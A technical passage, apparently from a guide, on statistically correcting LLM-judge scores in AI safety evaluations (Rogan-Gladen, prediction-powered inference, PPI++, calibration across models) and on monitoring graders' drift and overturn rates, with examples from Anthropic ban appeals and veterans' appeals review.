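Suppose a grader with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90 flags 24% of responses. The estimated true rate of unsafe responses is (0.24 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.14 / 0.70, or 20%. If 200 of 1,000 responses are unsafe, the grader flags 160 of them and 80 of the 800 safe ones, which gives 240 flags and matches the observed 24%.

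Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that an uncorrected score is too high when the true rate is low and too low when it is high. For this grader, the change comes at a true rate of 33%. A well-defended model with a true rate of 2% would score 11.4%.

#### When the denominator is close to zero

The denominator, Youden's *J*, is the share of unsafe responses the grader flags minus the share of safe responses it flags. If the two shares are equal, *J* is zero and the flags contain no information about the true rate.

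Dividing by a small *J* magnifies every error in the numbers above it. When *J* is 0.70, an error of 1 percentage point in the observed rate becomes 1.4 points in the corrected one. When *J* is 0.10, it becomes 10 points. Errors in the estimated sensitivity and specificity grow in the same way:

variance = [*r*(1 − *r*) ÷ *n* + (1 − *t*)² × *Sp*(1 − *Sp*) ÷ *m*₀ + *t*² × *Se*(1 − *Se*) ÷ *m*₁] ÷ *J*²

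Here *r* is the observed rate among *n* responses, *t* is the corrected rate, and *Se* and *Sp* are the sensitivity and specificity, estimated from *m*₁ unsafe and *m*₀ safe responses that people have labelled.

If the 24% comes from 1,000 responses, and the grader's error rates come from 100 unsafe and 100 safe responses, the corrected rate is 20% plus or minus 8 points. An evaluator who ignored grader error would report 24% plus or minus 2.6 points, a range that excludes the true rate. If the grader's sensitivity and specificity were both 0.60, the same samples would give a margin of 42 points, which is too wide to be useful.

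The variance formula is an approximation for large samples. Lee and colleagues adjust it for small ones, partly by adding one right and one wrong verdict to each group of labelled responses. In their simulations, the adjusted 95% intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time, while intervals around the raw score almost never did except near the crossover. *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (2025) corrected models' hallucination rates for the detector's errors and calculated the intervals from 10,000 simulated draws instead of a formula.

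#### When the formula fails

The estimate can be negative. If the grader above flagged only 8% of responses, the formula would give −3%, because a grader with a specificity of 0.90 should flag about 10% through false alarms alone. This can happen by chance when the true rate is close to zero, but it can also mean that the grader's specificity is higher on these responses than in the labelled sample.

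A grader that flags nothing is harder to correct for. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judges that check AI agents handling transactions, reports such a case and concludes that no reweighting could recover the true rate. The judge caught only about a fifth of the known kinds of defect. If a judge with sensitivity that low flags 10% of an agent's turns, the true rate could be anywhere from 29% to 56%, depending on the exact sensitivity and specificity. That range is only a rough illustration, because the paper measured sensitivity over kinds of defect and the formula requires sensitivity over individual turns.

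The same mismatch can make a corrected attack success rate badly wrong. Nguyen and colleagues recommend validating the whole procedure that selects and combines responses, not just the judge's verdict on a single response. In the earlier example of 90 attempts per request, a judge with 99% specificity on single responses counts about 60% of requests as successful attacks even though no response is harmful. Its specificity for whole requests is therefore only about 40%, and using that figure gives a corrected rate of zero. Using 99% instead, with a sensitivity of 80%, would raise the rate from 60% to nearly 75%.

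### Choosing a calibration sample

The responses that have both a judge's verdict and a human label are the calibration sample. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with a small pilot, for example 10 responses that people label safe and 10 that they label unsafe. The pilot gives rough error rates, which the evaluator can use to divide the rest of the labelling budget:

*m*₀ ÷ *m*₁ ≈ (1 ÷ observed rate − 1) × √((1 − specificity) ÷ (1 − sensitivity))

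For the grader above, the ratio is about 2.2, so a budget of 200 labels should cover about 138 safe responses and 62 unsafe ones. This lowers the margin from 8.0 points to 7.4. Specificity needs more labels because most responses are safe, so a small error in the false-alarm rate affects many of them.

In one example from Lee and colleagues, an interval less than 10 points wide requires about 200 labels, given a sensitivity of 0.90, a specificity of 0.70 and an observed rate of 30%. This example is favourable because its corrected rate is exactly zero, so the interval can extend only upward. With 200 labels, the interval in the 24% example is about 15 points wide.

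The main practical problem is finding enough unsafe responses, since nobody knows a response's true label before a person reads it. If 2% of responses are unsafe, a random sample of 200 will contain about four, far too few to estimate sensitivity. Evaluators could take unsafe responses from an older dataset or a more vulnerable model, but those may be easier or harder for the judge to recognise. They could also review more of the flagged responses, but they would need to weight the results to avoid verification bias.

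It may be better to ignore the judge and use only the human labels. Lee and colleagues worked out when a Rogan-Gladen estimate is more precise than the share of unsafe responses in the human sample, assuming plenty of labels and unlimited judge verdicts. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, the Rogan-Gladen estimate is more precise only when the true rate is between 17% and 83%. At a true rate of 2%, sensitivity and specificity would both have to be about 98%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, was accurate enough to beat human labels alone.

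### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects the score without estimating sensitivity or specificity. It works as follows:

1. The judge grades every response.
2. People label a random sample of the same responses.
3. The evaluator subtracts the human unsafe rate in the sample from the judge's unsafe rate in the sample.
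4. The evaluator subtracts that difference from the judge's unsafe rate on the remaining responses.

Suppose a judge grades 1,200 responses and people label 200 of them. The judge flags 48 of the 200 (24%) as unsafe and people call 40 unsafe (20%), so the judge's rate is 4 points too high. If the judge also flags 24% of the other 1,000, subtracting 4 points gives a corrected rate of 20%.

This is another form of the net change from the second section. In the sample, reviewers would overturn 16 of the judge's verdicts to safe and 8 to unsafe, a net change of −8 in 200, or −4 points. Adding this change to the raw score gives the corrected score. The method also works for scales that don't have a sensitivity or specificity, such as scores from 1 to 10.

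A refined version called PPI++ adjusts how much weight the judge gets:

corrected rate = human rate in sample + λ × (judge's rate on the rest − judge's rate in sample)

If the judge flags a smaller share of responses in the rest of the evaluation than in the sample, the sample probably contained more unsafe responses than usual, so the formula lowers the human rate. Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. The evaluator chooses the λ that minimises the variance of the estimate. In this example, that λ is about 0.51. If the judge is uninformative, the chosen λ is near zero, so the judge's labels add little error.

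#### Comparing the methods

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that in large samples prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than Rogan-Gladen whenever the judge is better than chance but imperfect. For safe-or-unsafe verdicts, they also proved that no standard method can improve on PPI++ with the best λ. Their variance formulas give these margins for the example with 1,200 responses:

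| Method | Corrected rate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 20% | ±5.5 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | 20% | ±7.4 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 20% | ±5.5 points |
| PPI++ | 20% | ±4.4 points |

Here the original form of prediction-powered inference is hardly better than ignoring the judge's verdicts, and Rogan-Gladen is worse. With PPI++, the 200 labels are about as informative as 312 labels would be without a judge.

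Chen and colleagues also tested the methods on human votes between pairs of chatbot answers, using 10% of the votes for calibration. The 90% intervals were 76 to 96 points wide for Rogan-Gladen, 35 to 44 for the original prediction-powered method and 27 to 30 for PPI++. The test was hard because the judges were weak (*J* was between 0.14 and 0.46) and there were only 41 to 49 human labels. Those labels alone would give intervals 24 to 26 points wide by the usual formula. The judges therefore don't seem to have added any precision, even with PPI++.

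*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) gives a rule of thumb that the squared correlation between a judge's scores and human scores should be at least 0.4, and that a judge below 0.2 is too poor to use. The judge in the table only just qualifies, with a squared correlation of 0.43. Arawjo's software requires at least 15 human labels to calculate a correction. Safety evaluators usually need many more, because if 2% of responses are unsafe, a random sample of 15 will contain no unsafe responses about three-quarters of the time.

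#### Reusing old labels

Prediction-powered inference requires the labelled responses to be a random sample of the evaluation. Rogan-Gladen can use a non-random sample, provided the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in the sample as in the evaluation. Lee and colleagues simulated labelled samples whose true rate differed from the evaluation's and found that prediction-powered inference was biased while Rogan-Gladen remained unbiased.

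Suppose an evaluator reuses labels from an older test in which half the responses were unsafe. With the same sensitivity of 0.80 and specificity of 0.90, the judge would have flagged 45% of all responses in that test, 5 points too few. Prediction-powered inference would therefore raise the new score from 24% to 29%, while the Rogan-Gladen correction would still give 20%.

PPI++ is therefore the better choice when evaluators can label a random sample of the responses they are scoring. Rogan-Gladen is useful when they have to rely on older labels, but only if the judge makes errors at the same rates on the new responses, which is a strong assumption.

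### One calibration for two models

That assumption often fails when evaluators compare two models, because the judge may find one model's safe responses harder to recognise. Suppose the 24% in the earlier example is model A's flag rate. Model B also has a true rate of 20%, and the judge's sensitivity is still 0.80, but its specificity on model B's responses is only 0.80. The judge flags 16% of model B's responses correctly and another 16% by mistake, for a total of 32%.

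| | Model A | Model B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rate | 20% | 20% | 0 points |
| Raw score | 24% | 32% | 8 points |
| Corrected with model A's error rates | 20% | 31% | 11 points |
| Corrected with each model's own error rates | 20% | 20% | 0 points |

Correcting both models' scores with the same calibration makes the false gap larger. The specificity in the numerator cancels when one corrected score is subtracted from the other, so the corrected difference is the raw difference divided by *J*, here 8 ÷ 0.70, or about 11.4. A lower *J* would widen the gap further.

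Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, derived a general formula for this bias. If an evaluator corrects model B with model A's error rates, the error in model B's score is

bias = [*t* × (*Se*ᴮ − *Se*ᴬ) − (1 − *t*) × (*Sp*ᴮ − *Sp*ᴬ)] ÷ *J*ᴬ

where *t* is model B's true rate. In the example this is 0.80 × 0.10 ÷ 0.70, or 11 points.

To study the bias with real judges, Fiedler had two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answer exam questions with known answers. The judges saw each model's reasoning without the final answer and decided whether it led to the correct answer. Fiedler used a third of the questions for calibration. The shared correction used labels for Qwen's answers only. The table shows Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points with 95% intervals, according to one judge, Mistral Large.

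| | Maths | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw judge scores | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared calibration | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate calibrations | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++, separate calibrations | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

In biology, Gemma was better than Qwen, but the shared correction put it 33 points behind, with an interval far from zero. The judge was barely better than chance on Gemma's biology answers, with a *J* of 0.09 compared with 0.38 on Qwen's. Separate Rogan-Gladen calibrations removed the false confidence but produced an interval more than 100 points wide, even with twice as many labels. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead using no more labels than the shared correction, though it overestimated the lead. These results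 all come from one random split of the questions, so some of that overestimate may be due to chance.

Fiedler recommends that evaluators estimate *J* separately for each model and publish the difference with an interval. A shared calibration is clearly risky when the interval excludes zero, but an interval that includes zero is not enough to justify one. In maths, the interval included zero and the shared correction still produced a wrong answer with high confidence.

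Evaluators also need to compare sensitivity and specificity separately, because both can differ between models even when *J* is the same. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) gives an example of two models that both have a true attack success rate of 50%. The judge classifies 80% of each model's responses correctly, but it reports a success rate of 46% for one and 60% for the other. Those figures imply a sensitivity of 76% and a specificity of 84% for the first model, and 90% and 70% for the second. *J* is 0.60 for both, yet a shared correction would widen the false gap from 14 points to 23.

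Judges make different errors on different models. The same paper cites researchers who found that two judges often mistook a distinctive safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for harm, but rarely made that mistake with other models. The paper suggests that a judge's errors can also vary by attack, for example because some attacks make a model produce nonsense that the judge counts as a success. It recommends publishing the judge's accuracy for each model and each attack method.

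A significance test on the raw scores does not protect against grader error. Arawjo describes a judge that had "substantial agreement" with people, yet would have led a researcher to publish a highly significant but false finding. Grading more responses reduces random error but not the judge's bias, so a large evaluation can make a false difference look very certain.

### Multiplying by precision

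Gao uses the same simple correction as *A Coin Flip for Safety*, multiplying the attack success rate by the judge's precision. In the 24% example, 160 of the 240 flags are correct, so precision is 67% and the corrected rate is 16%. This is 4 points below the true rate of 20% because it leaves out the 40 unsafe responses that the judge passed as safe.

This happens because the observed rate times precision is the share of responses that are both unsafe and flagged, so

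observed rate × precision = true rate × sensitivity

Multiplying the share of responses a judge flags by its precision gives a figure close to the true harm rate only if the judge flags nearly all harmful responses. In Gao's data, 45% of the responses were harmful. The HarmBench classifier, with a sensitivity of 97%, flagged 53%, and multiplying by its precision gives 44%. Qwen2.5-7B flagged 8% with a precision of 94%, which gives about 8%, less than a fifth of the true rate. Gao acknowledges that the correction doesn't help with judges whose main error is missing harmful responses.

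Dividing the product by sensitivity would fix it (16% ÷ 0.80 = 20%). But evaluators can't estimate sensitivity from flagged responses alone, and the reviewers in *A Coin Flip for Safety* saw only flagged responses.

### What to publish

Readers can redo these corrections if they have the counts, but percentages can easily mislead them. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), a study of temporal and linguistic weaknesses in models' safeguards, two experts labelled 270 responses. The judge had missed 26 harms and raised 10 false alarms. The paper gives a false negative rate of 9.6% and a false positive rate of 3.7%, but it divides both counts by all 270 responses.

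The judge's precision of 94.4% implies that about 194 of the responses were unsafe and 76 were safe. The judge therefore missed about 13% of the unsafe responses and wrongly flagged about 13% of the safe ones. For a model with a raw attack success rate of 20%, the Rogan-Gladen estimate would be 9% with those error rates, but 19% with the published ones.

The paper also calls its attack success rates lower bounds. That fits the sample as a whole, where corrections would add 16 unsafe verdicts. But at these error rates, the raw attack success rate would be too high for any model whose true rate is below about 50%.

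An evaluation that uses two layers of grading should publish:

- **Both graders' definitions.** For a judge, this means the model version, prompt, settings and threshold. For human reviewers, it means their expertise, instructions and voting rule. The report should also state whether the reviewers' verdicts replace the judge's and whether a verdict covers a response, an attempt or a whole request.
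- **How responses reached review.** Each group needs its total size, the number reviewed and the chance of selection. *Defense-as-Skill*, for example, states that its two audits covered 31.7% and 18.0% of cases. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) deliberately oversampled unsafe outcomes in an audit of 185 responses, so readers would need the selection chances to apply its results to the full evaluation.
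- **Counts in both directions.** The four counts of upheld and overturned verdicts should appear separately for each model and attack, with abstentions and missing reviews listed apart.
- **What the reviewers could see.** The report should state whether they knew the first verdict, the first grader's reasons or the name of the model under test.
- **Each grader's self-disagreement rate.** The report should also give the number of repeat runs behind it.
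- **Raw and corrected scores with intervals.** The report should name the method of correction, give the size of the calibration sample and say whether models shared it. It should also state which sources of uncertainty the intervals include, such as the choice of test responses, the choice of calibration responses and variation between runs of the judge.

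## Monitoring graders with overturn rates

A corrected score applies to one evaluation and one version of the grader. Evaluators who test models repeatedly also need to know whether the grader is getting worse. A rising overturn rate is a useful warning, but the rate can also rise because responses have become harder to grade, reviewers have become stricter, or reviewers are receiving different cases.

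### Anthropic's account bans

Anthropic bans users who break its rules, and banned users can appeal. These decisions are about users rather than a model's output, but the two years of totals Anthropic has published show how hard it can be to interpret a change in an overturn rate. The latest figures are in Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), and the earlier ones are in that report's January 2026 and August 2025 editions and in Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025).

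| Half-year | Bans | Appeals | Overturns | Overturns per appeal | Overturns per ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

In the last half-year, bans and appeals both rose about eightfold, while overturns rose about 25-fold. The totals fit several explanations:

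- **More of the bans were wrong.** A system that bans eight times as many accounts may be catching more innocent users.
- **The cases were different.** Anthropic's stated grounds for bans now include its Supported Region Policy, and a mistake about someone's location may be easier to prove than a mistake about misuse. But the January 2026 edition already listed that policy, when the overturn rate was 3.3%, so adding it can't be the whole explanation.
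- **The reviewers changed their standards.** They may have started giving users the benefit of the doubt.
- **Different people appealed.** Appeals per ban hardly moved (3.6%, then 3.5%), but wrongly banned users could still make up a larger share of those who appealed.
- **The periods don't match.** Some overturns may concern bans from an earlier half-year, and some appeals may still have been waiting for a decision.

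If reviewers are always right, the earlier formula for selection into appeal implies that the odds that a ban was wrong rose about 3.5-fold, or that the appeal rate of wrongly banned users rose about 3.5-fold relative to that of other banned users, or that some combination of the two occurred. The 0.37% isn't an error rate, because about 96% of the bans went unappealed. Anthropic could separate most of these explanations by having the same reviewers regrade a random sample of bans from each half-year under one standard, without knowing which half-year each ban came from.

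### Control charts

Even if nothing changes, an overturn rate moves up and down by chance. Walter Shewhart devised the control chart in the 1920s to distinguish this kind of variation from real changes in factory production. The evaluator plots the overturn rate for each period and draws limits around its long-run average, *p*:

limits = *p* ± 3 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

where *n* is the number of verdicts reviewed in each period. If reviewers check a random 200 verdicts a month and normally overturn 10%, the limits are 3.6% and 16.4%. A month at 15% needs no explanation, while a month at 17% does.

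The limits are wide because the evaluator checks the chart so often. With ordinary 95% limits, a grader that never changed would have a 71% chance of setting off at least one false alarm in two years. With the wider limits, the chance is about 7%, but real changes take longer to detect. If the true rate rose from 10% to 15%, each month's sample would have about a 31% chance of crossing the limit, so the alarm would take about three months on average. A common extra rule helps to catch small, lasting changes by also raising an alarm after eight periods in a row on the same side of the average.

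Unsafe and safe verdicts need separate charts, and the samples need to be random. A chart of Anthropic's appeals would show the jump to 10.6% far outside the limits, but would not help explain it.

### Anchor items

Evaluators can check whether the judge has changed by giving it the same responses every period. These anchor items and their human labels stay fixed, so new attacks or a new model under test can't affect the results.

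*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) tested this on a system in which a strong model judge monitors the quality of a product. When scores fall, either the product has become worse or the judge has become harsher. To tell which, the monitor regularly has the current judge rescore a random anchor item that has a human label. It then checks whether the gap between the judge's score and the human label has changed since the start.

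The monitor has to allow for constant checking. Li found that a common method, which runs a 5% significance test on recent results after every new observation, raised false alarms in 75% of runs where nothing had changed. The alternative works like a series of bets. An imaginary gambler starts with $1 and keeps betting that the gap has changed, and each result multiplies the money by

1 + stake × (starting gap − current gap)

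If the judge hasn't changed, the bets are fair, and the chance that the gambler *ever* reaches $20 is at most 5%, however often anyone looks. (Testing several criteria, or looking for both harsher and more lenient scores, requires a higher target.)

A second set of bets tracks the product's scores. If the anchor alarm goes off before the product alarm, or soon after it, Li's rule attributes the change to the judge. When Li silently replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash, the monitor detected a changed judge in all 60 runs. When Li gave the judge a stricter prompt, the rule correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs, and in all 240 on a second dataset. The rule fails when the product and the judge change together, because it then attributes the change only to the judge.

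Li's monitor also tracks an average gap, so it could miss a judge that became harsher on some items and more lenient on others. Safety evaluators should count changed verdicts in each direction as well. They can also give the anchors to their human reviewers as seeded cases, which helps to locate a change:

| What changed | Judge's verdicts on anchors | Reviewers' verdicts on anchors |
|---|---|---|
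| The judge | Shift | Stay the same |
| The reviewers' standards | Stay the same | Shift |
| The responses under test | Stay the same | Stay the same |

Anchors become less useful over time because reviewers start to remember them, developers may tune the judge's prompt on them, and an old set contains no examples of new attacks. Evaluators can replace a few at a time, so that each set overlaps with the previous one.

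### When the judge or rubric changes

A planned change to the judge is easier to check because evaluators can run the old and new judges on the same responses and see whether the two disagree more often than their self-disagreement rates predict. People should then label the disagreements and a random sample of the agreements. The new judge also needs its own estimates of sensitivity and specificity, and its own control chart.

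*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a routine of this kind for a judge that checks the reasons a service gives for its recommendations. Every week, at least three people label about 300 explanations, with extra weight on newer titles. The developers compare the judge's labels and each person's labels with the majority label. If the judge falls outside the normal human range, they retune it, review the new rubric by hand before using it, and keep the old one in case they need to revert to it.

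Comparing the judge with individual people is better than requiring a fixed level of agreement, such as 90%, because some weeks' items are harder than others. The comparison is slightly unfair to the judge, since each person's own vote helps decide the majority. The judge stayed within the human range throughout a large online trial, so the trial never tested the retuning procedure.

### Comparing graders

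When few of each grader's verdicts have been reviewed, a ranking of graders by overturn rate is mostly luck. For example, if reviewers overturn 5 of a grader's 7 verdicts, the rate is 71%, but the 95% Wilson interval runs from 36% to 92%.

Suppose 40 equally good graders each have 7 verdicts reviewed, and each has a true overturn rate of 30%. There is a 69% chance that at least one will have 5 or more overturned. About three will have none overturned and look perfect. A manager who retrained the worst grader would probably see an improvement the next month even if the training had no effect.

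Shrinkage reduces this problem by moving each grader's rate towards the group average, and moving it further when there are fewer reviews:

adjusted rate = (overturns + *k* × group average) ÷ (reviews + *k*)

The number *k* works like a set of extra reviews at the average rate. If *m* is the group average and *v* is the variance of the graders' true rates, then

*k* = *m*(1 − *m*) ÷ *v* − 1

With an average of 30% and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points between graders, *k* is 20. (The observed rates vary more than the true ones, so the analyst has to subtract the variation that small samples would produce anyway.)

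| Grader | Overturned | Raw rate | Adjusted rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 of 7 | 71% | 41% |
| B | 90 of 200 | 45% | 44% |
| C | 0 of 7 | 0% | 22% |

Grader B now has the highest rate, which makes sense because 200 reviews are much better evidence than 7. The adjusted rates are still estimates. Grader A's true rate could plausibly be from about 23% to 59%, so A may be no worse than average.

Shrinkage doesn't correct for differences in the questions graders get. If one grader gets all the chemistry questions, a high overturn rate may reflect the subject, so evaluators should assign responses at random or compare graders only within a subject.

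Some differences are too large to blame on small samples. *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication* (Ho, Marcus and Ray, 2021) cites two judges in the same US disability office who dealt with the same claimant population, yet one granted 89% of claims and the other 19%. The paper treats a gap like this as a reason to review both judges' work, since it doesn't show which of them is wrong.

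### Sending uncertain verdicts upward

An escalation rule determines which verdicts go to a stronger judge or a person. The simplest rule accepts verdicts when the first judge's confidence is above a threshold and escalates the rest.

To set the threshold, evaluators use human-labeled responses to find the lowest confidence at which the judge still agrees with people often enough, allowing for sampling error. To be 90% sure that people would disagree with no more than 10% of the accepted verdicts, they need at least 22 accepted verdicts with no disagreements, or 38 with one. This method works only if the judge is more reliable when it is more confident.

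Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, found that this condition often fails when a judge has to pick the best of many answers. Their method, published in August 2026, has two stages:

1. The judge makes a shortlist. The evaluator uses labelled examples to make it long enough to contain the answer people prefer with probability at least 1 − α.
2. The judge picks an answer from the shortlist if it leads the runner-up by a large enough margin. Otherwise the case goes to a stronger judge or a person. The evaluator sets the margin so that, when the shortlist contains the preferred answer, the pick is wrong with probability at most ε.

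For the cases the judge decides, the guarantee is

probability of agreeing with people ≥ (1 − ε)(1 − α)

If α and ε are both 10%, this is 81%, so up to 19% of the accepted choices could be wrong. The guarantee holds with a chosen level of confidence, such as 90%, because an unlucky set of labelled examples can produce a bad threshold. It also requires the new cases to resemble the labelled ones, and the shortlist to be no less reliable at larger margins.

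In tests with ten answers to choose from, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B agreed with people on only 54% to 60% of all cases. With the two-stage method, it decided 64% to 72% of cases and agreed with people on 88% to 90% of those.

A chain of three models, each larger than the last, decided up to 81% of cases. The paper reports that the largest model was needed for fewer than 30% of cases, but that figure leaves out the cases that all three models declined to decide. In the chain that reached 81%, the largest model must have run on about 42% of cases, so the savings are smaller than the 30% figure suggests.

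The guarantee is a poor fit for safety verdicts because a shortlist is of little use when there are only two possible verdicts. Overall agreement can also be high even when a judge misses harmful responses. If 20 of 1,000 responses are unsafe and a judge confidently calls all 1,000 safe, it agrees with people 98% of the time and escalates nothing. Safety evaluators should therefore set separate thresholds for safe and unsafe verdicts. They should also send a random sample of confident verdicts to reviewers, because attackers look for responses that the judge gets confidently wrong.

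### Incentives

People sometimes decide differently when they know someone may overturn their decisions. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (2024) studied tennis umpires before and after the Hawk-Eye camera system began to review their calls, and found that they became more likely to call close balls "in". Before review, umpires wrongly called "in" about 25% of the balls that landed just outside the line, and under review this rose by 8.5 percentage points. An "out" call stops the rally, so having one overturned may be more embarrassing. Umpires' total errors on close calls still fell, according to the summary in *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026).

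Their own study found that baseball umpires adjusted their calls near the part of the strike zone where they had just been overturned, but that the change didn't consistently last into the next game. A few corrections may therefore do little to retrain a human grader.

Safety graders have a strong incentive to avoid unsafe verdicts if reviewers check those more often. Suppose reviewers check every unsafe verdict and 5% of safe ones, and a grader thinks a response is 60% likely to be unsafe. Flagging it carries a 40% chance of an overturn, while passing it carries a 3% chance (60% × 5%). In general, a grader who only wanted to avoid overturns would flag a response only if

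chance it is unsafe > *u* ÷ (*u* + *s*)

where *u* and *s* are the shares of unsafe and safe verdicts that reviewers check. Here the grader would have to be 95% sure. Equal review rates bring this down to 50%, so it is risky to use overturn rates in performance reviews when most of the checking is on one side.

Reviewers face pressure too, and may defer to a senior colleague or uphold doubtful verdicts to avoid an argument. At the US agency that makes the initial decisions on veterans' benefits, staff can contest errors that count against them in performance reviews. *Deficiencies in the Quality Review Team Program* (VA OIG, 2020), a report by the Department of Veterans Affairs' inspector general, found that this procedure did not promote objectivity and that some errors were wrongly removed from employees' records.

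#### Reviewing veterans' appeals

The best evidence on how such pressure affects a review programme comes from the Board of Veterans' Appeals, which hears veterans' challenges to those initial decisions. Veterans who lose there can go to a separate court, which may reverse the Board's decision or remand it (send it back for more work).

For nearly 15 years, a team of attorneys reviewed a random 5% to 10% of the Board's draft decisions. When they found a legal error, they wrote to the judge, who could correct it before issuing the decision. *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) compared reviewed and unreviewed decisions using records of nearly 600,000 cases. Because the selection was random, the two groups should have differed only in whether they were reviewed. The review had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed or how often the court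 remanded the case.

The Board nevertheless reported that 91% to 95% of its decisions were accurate. *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, an article two of the researchers wrote for SIEPR, a Stanford research institute, compares this with the court's rulings. The court reversed or remanded about three-quarters of the appealed decisions that the attorneys had passed as free of errors. The attorneys also found inadequate reasoning one-sixth as often as the court did in the same decisions.

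Veterans choose which decisions to appeal, and a remand may not change the outcome, so the three-quarters figure doesn't mean that most of the Board's decisions were wrong. But selection can't explain the one-sixth figure, which compares verdicts on the same cases. The attorneys were applying a much more lenient standard than the court.

Ho and colleagues conclude that the programme probably failed by design, because every error the attorneys reported lowered the accuracy rate the Board presented to Congress. David Ames, a co-author who had run the review office, told Stanford News (*Stanford Research Finds Flaws in Veterans' Claims System*, 2019) that its attorneys were producing "an essentially arbitrary number that glossed over quality problems".

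The gap was still there years later. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, examined the programme in *VA Disability Benefits* (2023). In fiscal year 2022, reviewers found errors in 144 of 1,779 draft decisions under the Board's newer appeals system, an accuracy rate of 91.9%. The margin of error is about 1.3 percentage points, but reviewers counted only errors they considered "undebatable". From 2019 to 2022, the court remanded over 80% of appealed cases at least in part.

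The Board objects that most remands are for inadequate explanations, that adequacy is a subjective standard, and that the court rarely reverses the Board's decisions. Lawyers for the two sides also agree to many remands before a judge looks at the case. GAO replies that in these agreements the department generally admits that it made an error or needs more information.

The Board's judges rejected only 0.35% of the reviewers' feedback between October 2023 and April 2024, according to GAO. This low rate could mean that the judges defer to the reviewers, or that the reviewers raise only errors nobody could dispute.

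Ho, Marcus and Ray recommend testing the review standard against an outside measure, such as whether courts remand decisions that passed review as often as decisions that weren't reviewed. Courts don't check the verdicts in safety evaluations, but a developer can take a random sample of cases in which its own reviewers upheld the verdict and send them to independent experts, who grade them blind and have no stake in the score.
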